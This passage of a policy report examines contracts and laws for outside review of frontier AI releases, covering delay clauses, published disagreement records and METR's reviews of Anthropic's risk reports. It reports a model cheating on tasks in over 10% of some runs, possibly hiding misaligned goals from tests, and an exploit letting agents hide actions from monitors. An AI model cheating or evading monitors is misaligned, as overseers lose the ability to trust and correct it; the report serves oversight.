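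The closest proposal found for this report, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping. A delay clause might, for example, freeze the release if an attack works in more than 10% of attempts, and lift the freeze only once the developer gets the rate below 2%. With a single 10% threshold, the developer could block a few of the reviewer's prompts, score 9.9% on the next test and launch. The reviewer should also test variations of the attack, since a filter might recognise only the original wording.

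The reviewer needs a deadline too. If it has three days to test a fix and fails to respond, the developer should not have to keep waiting.

### Who may override the objection

The right to delay means very little if the chief executive can override an objection on the day it arrives. A board committee has more distance from the launch, although its members may still own shares or want to support management. The natural choices would be the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI. OpenAI writes that this committee and an internal advisory group "may" take part in its safety determinations. A delay clause could require the committee to decide once a reviewer objects.

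The parties can allow an override at any time or only when the delay period ends. An early override saves money when the objection is obviously wrong, but allowing one gives management a reason to press the committee for it immediately. Waiting until the end guarantees the developer and the reviewer some time to work on the problem. An exception is sensible if the delay would cause serious harm, for example when the new model contains an urgent fix for a model customers already use.

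Everyone who votes to override should sign a written explanation that answers the reviewer's evidence. People tend to read a document more carefully before signing it, though this requirement will not stop a determined committee. The signatures also identify who made the decision if the objection later proves right. The contract should name substitutes for absent members so that a holiday does not cause a delay.

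### Release or hold at expiry

The clause needs a default in case the period ends before anyone has decided, and the choice of default affects how both sides behave from the first day.

If the default is release, a reviewer cannot block a model by being slow, understaffed or unwilling to commit itself. But the developer can use up the reviewer's time by answering questions late, then send a fix on the last afternoon and launch the next morning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI that has this default. Under the framework, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could launch if the evaluator missed its deadline. The strength of such a review is limited by the evaluator's capacity to finish on time.

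If the release stays on hold by default, the developer has a strong reason to respond quickly, but the reviewer can block the model by doing nothing. A right to a ten-day delay would then become a veto unless somebody could override it.

De Mooy chooses release. She writes about government review, and she wants a maximum period after which the developer may go ahead unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons. Before then, the review must end in one of five outcomes, each with a written rationale tied to published standards:

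- The developer may proceed.
- The developer may proceed with conditions.
- The developer may deploy the model to a limited group.
- The developer must wait for a bounded period while the reviewer gets more evidence.
- The government restricts the model under a legal authority that it identifies.

The closed list prevents a reviewer from holding up a model indefinitely while it "continues to assess" it. The written reasons give the developer something specific to fix or contest. The first four outcomes would work in a private contract. The fifth would have to become a referral to a government with the legal authority to restrict a model, since a private reviewer has none. The fourth outcome also needs a limit, because a reviewer could otherwise order one bounded delay after another.

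Private parties can also make the default depend on who has failed to act. If the reviewer misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. If the developer has not answered the objection, or its own committee has not decided, the release stays on hold. This way, neither side can get what it wants by waiting. The developer can end the hold by answering the objection and asking its committee for a decision, so the reviewer does not have a veto.

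### How drug trials combine the two defaults

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* lists medicines among the American precedents for vetting AI models before release. The most useful part of drug regulation for writing a delay clause is the step where a company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to start testing a medicine in people, years before it goes on sale.

The FDA has 30 days from receiving the application to object. If it doesn't, the trial may begin. If it does, it imposes a "clinical hold" on grounds listed in its regulations, such as an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or too little information to assess the risks. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to reply, but the hold remains until the agency lifts it, even if the reply is late. A company that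 disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider.

If the regulator does not respond, the company can therefore go ahead unless the regulator has already objected. To sell the drug, the company must wait for approval, even if the FDA misses its target of deciding on a standard application in about ten months. The rules are stricter when a mistake could affect millions of patients than when it would affect a small group of volunteers.

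A developer could copy this pattern by letting a limited release go ahead unless the reviewer objects in time, but requiring the reviewer's approval before publishing a model's weights. The list of grounds and the duty to explain would also work well in a contract.

A private contract cannot reproduce the FDA's open-ended hold, which depends on public authority, as a bank examiner's powers do. A drug's active molecule also stays the same during the review, whereas a developer may alter a model several times in a month. A patent often protects a drug company from direct copies while it waits, but an AI developer's rival may release a similar model within a week. This is another reason to keep private delays much shorter than the FDA's.

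### Appeals

De Mooy argues that a developer should receive a written explanation of a restriction and a specified way to get it lifted, and should then be able to appeal to another government authority. A private contract could name an arbitrator with technical knowledge. The arbitrator should decide only whether the objection meets the terms of the clause, for example whether a reported attack works on the release candidate. Asking whether the model is safe enough would restart the review.

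It is probably best to keep both the freeze and the ten-day clock running during an appeal and give the arbitrator two days to rule. A developer would appeal every objection if doing so lifted the freeze, and a slow arbitrator would lengthen the delay if the clock stopped until the ruling. The reviewer should also be able to appeal, since the developer might claim that a change is too small for the clause to cover.

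### A fixed wait that needs no objection

All of these rules work only if a reviewer is willing to object. A clause could instead delay every new model's release by a set number of days, whatever anyone finds.

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, applies this idea to a developer's internal use of a model. Her rule requires the developer to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so changing even one weight produces a different hash. The developer may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of calendar days has passed. Wang proposes that a legislature start at 10 days and possibly raise the figure to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear in more capable models.

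The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint in the family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer could keep training a checkpoint while it waited. Wang decided against blocking this training because a block would lead developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. She also expects that if training were paused, research ideas would accumulate and produce a larger jump in capability when it resumed.

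Emergencies are an exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a model that could counter it, the auditor may authorise early use of that one checkpoint against that incident. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the permission.

Wang leaves several details open, including how quickly that body must act and what penalty a developer would face for wrongly claiming that a model was not covered. "Substantially more capable" also needs a definition that a developer cannot easily evade. The hash proves which weights the developer filed, but the auditor still needs a way to check which weights the company's engineers are using. The hash also does not cover the filters and other safeguards around a model, which a developer can change without changing the weights.

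Anthropic is already trying a version of the fixed wait. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that, for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on developing later ones. It may still use the model for safety and security work during those days. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would let a government agency extend it.

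Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is forbidden and which is exempt as safety work. This is a weakness because a tool that helps researchers find a model's flaws may also help them train a better model. METR's embedded team might be able to check how Anthropic makes these decisions, but someone would have to give the team that task.

A fixed wait has two advantages over a right to object. The reviewer does not have to accuse a company it depends on for access, and the developer can plan around a known date. But the wait delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and the developer can release the model when the wait ends even if the tests went badly.

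A waiting period may also slow AI development less than its length suggests, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. This is a problem for anyone who wants to slow the whole field, but it helps a reviewer who only wants time to test, since it suggests that a short wait would not set the developer back much.

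The two approaches work well together. A fixed wait guarantees time for testing, and an objection during the wait can extend it.

### A sample clause

The clause below assumes the contract already guarantees the reviewer its testing time. The numbers are illustrative, all days are calendar days, and day 0 is the day the developer receives the objection. The contract names the members of the "release committee", most of whom do not profit from the launch.

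1. The reviewer may object if it can bypass a safeguard on which the risk assessment relies, or if the evidence does not support a conclusion on which the release depends.
2. The lead reviewer and a senior colleague from outside the review team sign the objection. They send it to the developer and the release committee within two days of confirming the finding.
3. The objection identifies the version tested, sets out the evidence and states what would resolve the problem.
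4. From day 0 the developer does not release the model, publish its weights or admit new users. If the objection concerns loss of control, the developer also suspends large-scale autonomous use inside the company. Testing and repairs continue.
5. By day 6 the developer delivers a fix or a written answer. The reviewer replies within three days. If the developer is late, every later date moves back by the same number of days.
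6. The freeze ends when the reviewer withdraws the objection, confirms the fix or misses its deadline to reply.
7. Otherwise, on day 10 the release committee chooses release, release with conditions, limited release or a single extension of up to five days. Members who vote to release over the objection sign their reasons. Until the committee decides, the freeze continues.
8. The committee may decide earlier only if it unanimously finds that waiting would cause serious harm.
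9. Either side may ask the arbitrator whether an objection or a release complies with this clause. The arbitrator rules within two days, and the other deadlines continue to run.

Suppose a reviewer finds, two days before a planned launch, that a simple attack gets past a model's biology safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. The reviewer sends its objection that day (day 0), and the clause stops the launch planned for day 2. On day 1, the developer's engineers reproduce the attack.

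| Response | Launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a filter on day 6, and the reviewer confirms on day 8 that it works | Day 8 | 6 days |
| The developer adds a filter on day 6, and the reviewer does not reply | After the deadline on day 9 | 7 days |
| The developer disputes the danger, the reviewer maintains its objection, and the committee approves release | Day 10 | 8 days |
| The filter fails, and the committee grants the full extension before approving release | Day 15 | 13 days |
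| The developer does not answer | No launch until it answers or the committee invokes the emergency exception | No fixed limit |

If the reviewer had found the attack eight days earlier, the first response would not have delayed the launch. The third response shows the limits of the clause, since the model is released with the weakness still in it. By then, however, named people have read the evidence and signed their reasons for going ahead.

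### Whether a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help the parties decide how long a delay to allow and how reliable a reviewer has to be. A delay pays when

p × f × H > c × d

where p is the chance that the objection is right, f is the share of the harm that a fix during the delay would prevent, H is the expected harm if the objection is right and the model launches anyway, c is the cost of each day's delay, and d is the number of days.

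Suppose, for example, that f is 0.5, H is $2 billion, c is $3 million and d is 10. The delay costs $30 million and prevents $1 billion of harm if the objection is right. The break-even value of p is therefore $30 million divided by $1 billion, or 3%, so a delay is worthwhile even if the reviewer is wrong 19 times out of 20.

There is still a limit to how many false alarms the developer should tolerate. Suppose two of 100 releases have a flaw that would cause this much harm. The reviewer catches both, which prevents $2 billion of harm in total, but it also objects to some of the other 98.

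| False alarms | Chance that an objection is right | Total cost of delays | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | $300 million | $1.7 billion |
| 20 | 9% | $660 million | $1.34 billion |
| 64 | 3% | $1.98 billion | $20 million |
| 98 | 2% | $3 billion | Loss of $1 billion |

Resolving false alarms faster makes them much less costly. If each took three days instead of ten, a reviewer that objected to all 100 releases would cost $942 million, less than half of the harm it prevented. Negotiators worried about false alarms may therefore gain more from a quick retest and a fast arbitrator than from a stricter trigger. But a developer that has faced dozens of mistaken objections may stop taking objections seriously or find another reviewer.

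The result depends heavily on the other numbers, which nobody knows precisely. If H is $200 million, the break-even rises to 30%. The value of f is usually lower for a model on the company's own servers than for one with published weights, because engineers might fix the flaw within days of launch. If that makes f 0.05, the break-even also rises to 30%.

The formula also leaves out a lot. A dollar figure is a poor measure of deaths, and some people would reject any calculation that trades them against revenue. c covers only the developer's losses, although users also lose something when a better model arrives late. If a competitor releases an equally vulnerable model that week, criminals may use that one, and the delay prevents less harm. The delayed company may also lose customers to the competitor for years, which would cost it much more than ten days of sales.

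Finally, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer only $100 million of the $2 billion, its own break-even would be 60%, and it would reject many delays that would benefit everyone else. The parties should therefore agree on the clause well before a launch, when neither knows which model it will delay.

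## Publishing a disagreement before launch

Many developers will refuse a clause that lets reviewers delay a release, and even with one, a committee can approve the release before the weakness is fixed. In either case, the reviewer can still negotiate for the right to publish its disagreement before launch. The developer keeps the decision, but has to make it knowing that others have read the objection.

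### How a published objection can affect a launch

An executive can ignore a private objection with little consequence, because few people will hear of it. If the reviewer publishes the objection, an executive who approves the launch anyway can't later claim that nobody foresaw the problem. Directors and customers can ask why the developer thinks the reviewer is wrong, and a regulator learns which evidence to ask for.

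Employees may be best placed to use a recorded disagreement, because they can compare it with evidence that outsiders never see. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic shares its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

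Publishing a disagreement works much better before launch. A director who agrees with the reviewer only has to postpone a product at that point, but a month later would have to withdraw one that customers rely on. Customers who have rebuilt their software around a model are unlikely to drop it over a disputed paragraph in a risk assessment. Once the model is out, the developer can most easily change the wording of that assessment, which is mostly what Anthropic changed after METR's late reviews this spring.

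A developer could keep the reviewer's record of disagreement in its confidentiality check until after the launch, so the contract needs a small release gate that bars the launch until the record has been public for, say, two days. If the developer misses its deadline for the check, the reviewer should be free to publish a short version that gives the disputed claim, the reviewer's verdict and how serious it considers the problem. The contract can state that these details are never confidential.

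### What the record should contain

Anthropic's policy lists what outside reviewers of a Risk Report should address. They should assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, say which key claims they dispute and why, and identify what would reduce the risks further. For passages Anthropic has removed from the public version, they should describe the general nature and scope of the removals, judge the stated reasons, and consider whether Anthropic has struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's. They should also say whether any removed passage is material to a disagreement.

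It especially helps readers to know whether the missing passage is material to the dispute. If it is irrelevant, they can weigh the two arguments themselves, but if the dispute depends on it, they have to decide whom to trust.

The list was not designed for a launch decision, and it leaves things out. It asks about redactions in Anthropic's report but not about cuts Anthropic makes to the reviewer's own text, which can matter more. It also asks only whether redactions affect disagreements, although a reviewer's agreement may depend on hidden evidence too. It does not ask for the reviewer's confidence, or for the access and time it had. Nor does it require an answer from Anthropic. A disagreement record should have six parts:

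- **The disputed claim**, in the developer's own words, with the version of the document and of the model.
- **The reviewer's reasons and confidence.** The reviewer should distinguish a claim it believes is false from one the developer has not shown to be true.
- **Access and time**, including what the reviewer asked for and did not get, and what it had no time to examine.
- **Removed material**, from both the developer's document and the reviewer's, and whether it affects any conclusion.
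- **The developer's answer** to each objection, with reasons for anything it rejects.
- **The decision**: who approved the release, when, and whether they had read the full objection.

METR has a good model for the fourth part. In one sentence at the top of its Frontier Risk Report, it states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

For the second part, METR rates each of the developer's main claims separately on information, reasoning and whether METR agrees, and sorts its objections by severity. A "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty, but the key conclusion still holds. A "critical" issue would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR has used this scale in two reviews of Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 and found no critical issues in either.

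### The sabotage review of March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it disputed some steps in the argument.

One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR rated its agreement with this claim "uncertain". It expected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked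 the two models in the same way. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This evidence suggested that the assessment could miss things, but it did not prove that the model had dangerous goals.

METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to detect dangerous new abilities.

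Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic focused on reinforcement learning as the source of misalignment, while METR thought earlier stages of training could plausibly produce it too. The other was that Anthropic should state more clearly, preferably in a testable form, which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Six significant issues remained, including all three about the model's ability to hide its goals. The revision made the argument clearer and more complete but did not resolve the main disagreement.

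Anthropic privately told METR that its own experiments with one sabotage test had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. When a private answer completely resolved an objection, METR marked the objection as resolved by correspondence instead of deleting it, so readers could see that it had been raised even if they could not see everything that had satisfied METR.

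METR found the five redactions in Anthropic's report mostly reasonable. It thought publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm and taught the public little about the risk. But it noted that Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and that part of another could safely have been public. In METR's own review, the confidentiality check led to only one change, a vaguer wording of a minor issue.

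### The automated-research review of May 2026

METR next reviewed the automated-research section of the February Risk Report and judged Anthropic's case inadequate. It still agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of this kind, because by then METR had its own test results and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A headline such as "METR rejects Anthropic's risk assessment" would have been badly misleading.

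Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several faults with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 49%.
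- Three employees had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and not with those who had given reassuring answers, which could have biased the result.
- The survey's opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged them towards lower estimates.
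- METR's own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately.

METR also found two gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without explaining why AI research would be automated first. Anthropic also considered only whether a model could take over research completely, but progress could still speed up dramatically if models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

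The second gap turned out to be important. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although AI was still mainly assisting researchers rather than replacing them. This shows that a company could satisfy itself that full automation was far off and still miss a speed-up like this. It does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, because newer models had contributed to the speed-up.

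Anthropic's main planned correction was much narrower. The Risk Report stated that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and it objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Because METR expected Anthropic to correct this, it removed the objection and one minor issue from its updated review. It also upgraded the section's presentation of evidence from a significant issue to sufficient. Four significant issues with the reasoning remained, and METR did not change its verdict.

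METR wrote the updated review before Anthropic had published any of these changes. That works for a periodic report, but a record issued before a launch should cover only text the developer has already finalised. Otherwise the reviewer may withdraw an objection in return for a correction the developer never makes.

### What readers learned from the redacted November assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence. Under the terms included in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026),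 a German repost of METR's text, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

METR still published its estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a rough range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It could also disclose part of its supporting evidence, which was that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It listed the kinds of data it had seen, mentioned about 15 staff interviews, and disclosed that Anthropic had withheld some relevant information as too sensitive. It also reported that its researchers disagreed among themselves, and included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

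For other findings, readers had to take METR's word. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR admitted that its understanding of them had changed several times as more detailed information arrived, so the missing analysis is a serious loss. METR also acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

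Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too and increase the risks METR was worried about. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes him one of the two people who approve its releases. His argument is reasonable, but someone with less at stake should check it. Anthropic could, for example, show the full text to its Long-Term Benefit Trust or a second reviewer, who would state publicly whether the redactions were justified.

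The published conclusions let outsiders hold Anthropic to its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If Anthropic agreed, its models would count as highly capable, and any heavily redacted Risk Report on them would need a full outside review. The public figures don't show whether it did cross the threshold, because the policy requires a doubling and the confidence interval starts at 1.5. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold.

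### Who controls the text

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. In the negotiations Reuters described, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed from reports, not to approve their full text. It added that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

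These replies don't define what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and one of Reuters' sources pointed out that a trade secret may also be what readers need to judge a model's risk. If "confidential" covers anything that is not already public, the developer can remove almost all the evidence while leaving the conclusions unchanged. A contract should list the protected categories, such as model architecture and customer data, and let the reviewer publicly contest a redaction. Reuters reports that METR is now allowed to contest Anthropic's redactions publicly, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

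Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve newer evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. This requirement applies to SecureBio, even though SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report. Anthropic is right that a new evaluator may misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret, but it could address both problems by commenting on a draft and requesting narrow redactions. The approval requirement also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's promise, in its policy, that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports will face no restrictions beyond confidentiality. Anthropic presumably does not consider SecureBio's work on the August Risk Report a review under that policy.

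Apollo Research has unusually detailed terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes in his account of the embedded assessments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so because the information is unflattering. A ban on suppressing bad news is hard to enforce, since a developer can usually find another reason to object to a sentence. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably the better protection.

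The table compares the terms of several reviews.

| Review | Could the developer block publication? | Could the reviewer disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's spring 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports | Yes, under a general veto that Anthropic did not use | Yes |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the post | Not stated |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | They agreed to publish only a summary | No |
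| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Not its overall conclusions on risk | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | Yes, and it may contest them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, approval required | Not stated |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not for being unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect its conclusions |

The monitoring test shows how much a summary can leave out. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The summary did disclose an exploit that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had cut anything from the summary.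 METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

A reviewer may also soften its own text. After investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings, but acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction choices partly because they feared deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Redaction rules can't prevent this kind of softening, but it helps if the reviewer also publishes the version it first delivered, as METR does with its reviews of Anthropic.

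### What employees can tell a reviewer

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything it learned from an OpenAI employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation"). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records it has, or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo cannot access the relevant records, Apollo can report that it could not confirm whether monitoring had been continuous. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistaken recollections, but readers may not realise how serious the unconfirmed point was.

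The rule also does not protect the engineer. According to Mowshowitz, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. He says the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He does not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but he sees a potential chilling effect on other employees.

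A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and Mowshowitz's account does not establish what the three researchers shared. But employees who are unsure what they are allowed to disclose will probably say nothing. The developer should give staff a written list of what they may discuss with reviewers and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it. A reviewer who asks for an attestation should ask about the fact without naming the employee who mentioned it.

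### Whether a record is only publicity

Critics can fairly object that a developer willing to release a dangerous model will also tolerate a few days of bad press. Anthropic's response to METR gives this objection some support. On 12 March, METR publicly criticised the sabotage report for overstating the staff survey's results by reporting that none of the 16 employees thought the model could soon replace a researcher. The Risk Report still contained a similar statement on 27 April, although Anthropic had disclosed the five employees' initial answers in its system card. If a public objection could not quickly get one sentence changed, it seems unlikely to stop a launch worth billions of dollars.

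But the reviews did have effects. Anthropic revised its sabotage report before METR had published anything, perhaps because it knew that METR would. Preparing a record of disagreement may therefore achieve more than publishing it, since a developer can fix a problem before an embarrassing objection becomes public.

The November assessment also reached people with power over Anthropic. It appeared shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and added that Congress should want to see the full report. Investors and legislators can pressure a company in ways that METR cannot. So far, Anthropic has responded with explanations and a promise of further analysis, but has not changed its release decision.

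These cases do not fully test the objection. The two spring reviews covered models that Anthropic had already released, and METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, so the company had little reason to reconsider a release. A harder test would be a reviewer reporting a critical problem two days before a launch. Even then, a determined developer could well ignore the published disagreement if the danger was mainly to people other than its customers, or if the argument depended on redacted evidence. A reviewer who can get a right to delay should therefore take it, and use the published record to disclose any override.

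### A model record

The example below concerns an imaginary model with a launch planned for 20 May. The developer has not agreed to any delay beyond the two days that the record must be public.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | 18 May |
| Model tested | Release candidate, received 29 April |
| Disputed claim | "Our safeguards reliably prevent detailed help with biological weapons." (Risk assessment, version of 29 April) |
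| Reviewer's position | Disagrees. Critical, because the case for release depends on this claim. |
| Reasons | A simple attack got past the biology filter in 30 of 100 attempts. Three of five variations also worked. |
| Confidence | Almost certain that the attack works; about 70% confident that the answers would meaningfully help someone with basic training |
| Access and time | Three staff for 11 days, with and without safeguards. The developer declined to share its account-monitoring records. |
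| Not examined | Attacks in languages other than English; attacks spread over several accounts |
| Removed from this record | Instructions for the attack, at the reviewer's suggestion: no effect on the conclusion. Details of the filter's design, at the developer's request: without them, readers cannot judge how quickly the developer could fix it. |
| Developer's answer | Accepts that the attack works. Rejects the "critical" rating because account monitoring would catch repeated attempts. Will strengthen the filter by 3 June. |
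| Reviewer's reply | Maintains the objection, having seen no evidence of how quickly monitoring catches an attacker |
| Decision | The chief executive and the head of safety, both named, read the full objection and approved the release on 16 May. Their signed reasons are attached. The board received the objection on 10 May. |
| Next update | The reviewer will retest the filter and publish the result by 10 June. |

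If the developer does not answer in time, the reviewer writes "No answer by the deadline" in that row and publishes the record anyway. If the developer fixes the filter before 18 May, the reviewer retests it and records the objection as resolved, with the date and the version that passed.

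## What governments can require or block

A developer can refuse to let reviewers delay a release or record their disagreement, but it has to obey the law. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get outside approval before releasing a frontier model. Both rely mainly on voluntary commitments and reporting duties, and both can restrict a model in serious cases.

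What a law adds to a private review depends on whether an outsider must examine the model before release, who can block or postpone the release, what happens when the review deadline passes, and whether the public sees the result.

### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify.

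The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may get it before the public does. If they get it two weeks before the public launch, the government could have it up to 44 days before the launch. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days of review, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

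Nobody can use the order to block a release. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, and it sets no consequence for when the 30 days end, so a developer can launch with or without a verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The White House accord doesn't close these gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a voluntary framework, not a law.

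Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at the compliance firm TrustNet, told TechTarget that taking part in the review can become an unofficial requirement for developers. Companies that want government contracts have a reason to cooperate, and banks or hospitals might start asking whether a model has been reviewed.

The agencies finished the framework for testing AI models by their 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The government could therefore find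 a serious problem in a model without the model's customers hearing of it. A private reviewer with a right to publish has no more power over the release, but can warn them.

### Stopping a model with export controls

The US government used an export-control order in the summer of 2026 to stop Anthropic's models, which were shut down for 19 days.

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing such technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. An online model has users in many countries, and its developer often doesn't know their nationality. This probably helps explain how a rule about exports could cut off American customers too.

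The department doesn't need an outside review before it acts, and De Mooy found no published criteria for the shutdown and no defined path to reinstatement. A company would also struggle to challenge such an order in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review.

These controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so they suit a model that could help a hostile state break into computer networks but are poorly suited to a reviewer's doubts about how well a developer has tested for deception. They don't give the government a general right to examine models. De Mooy notes that officials have no statutory authority to make companies hand over models unless they invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

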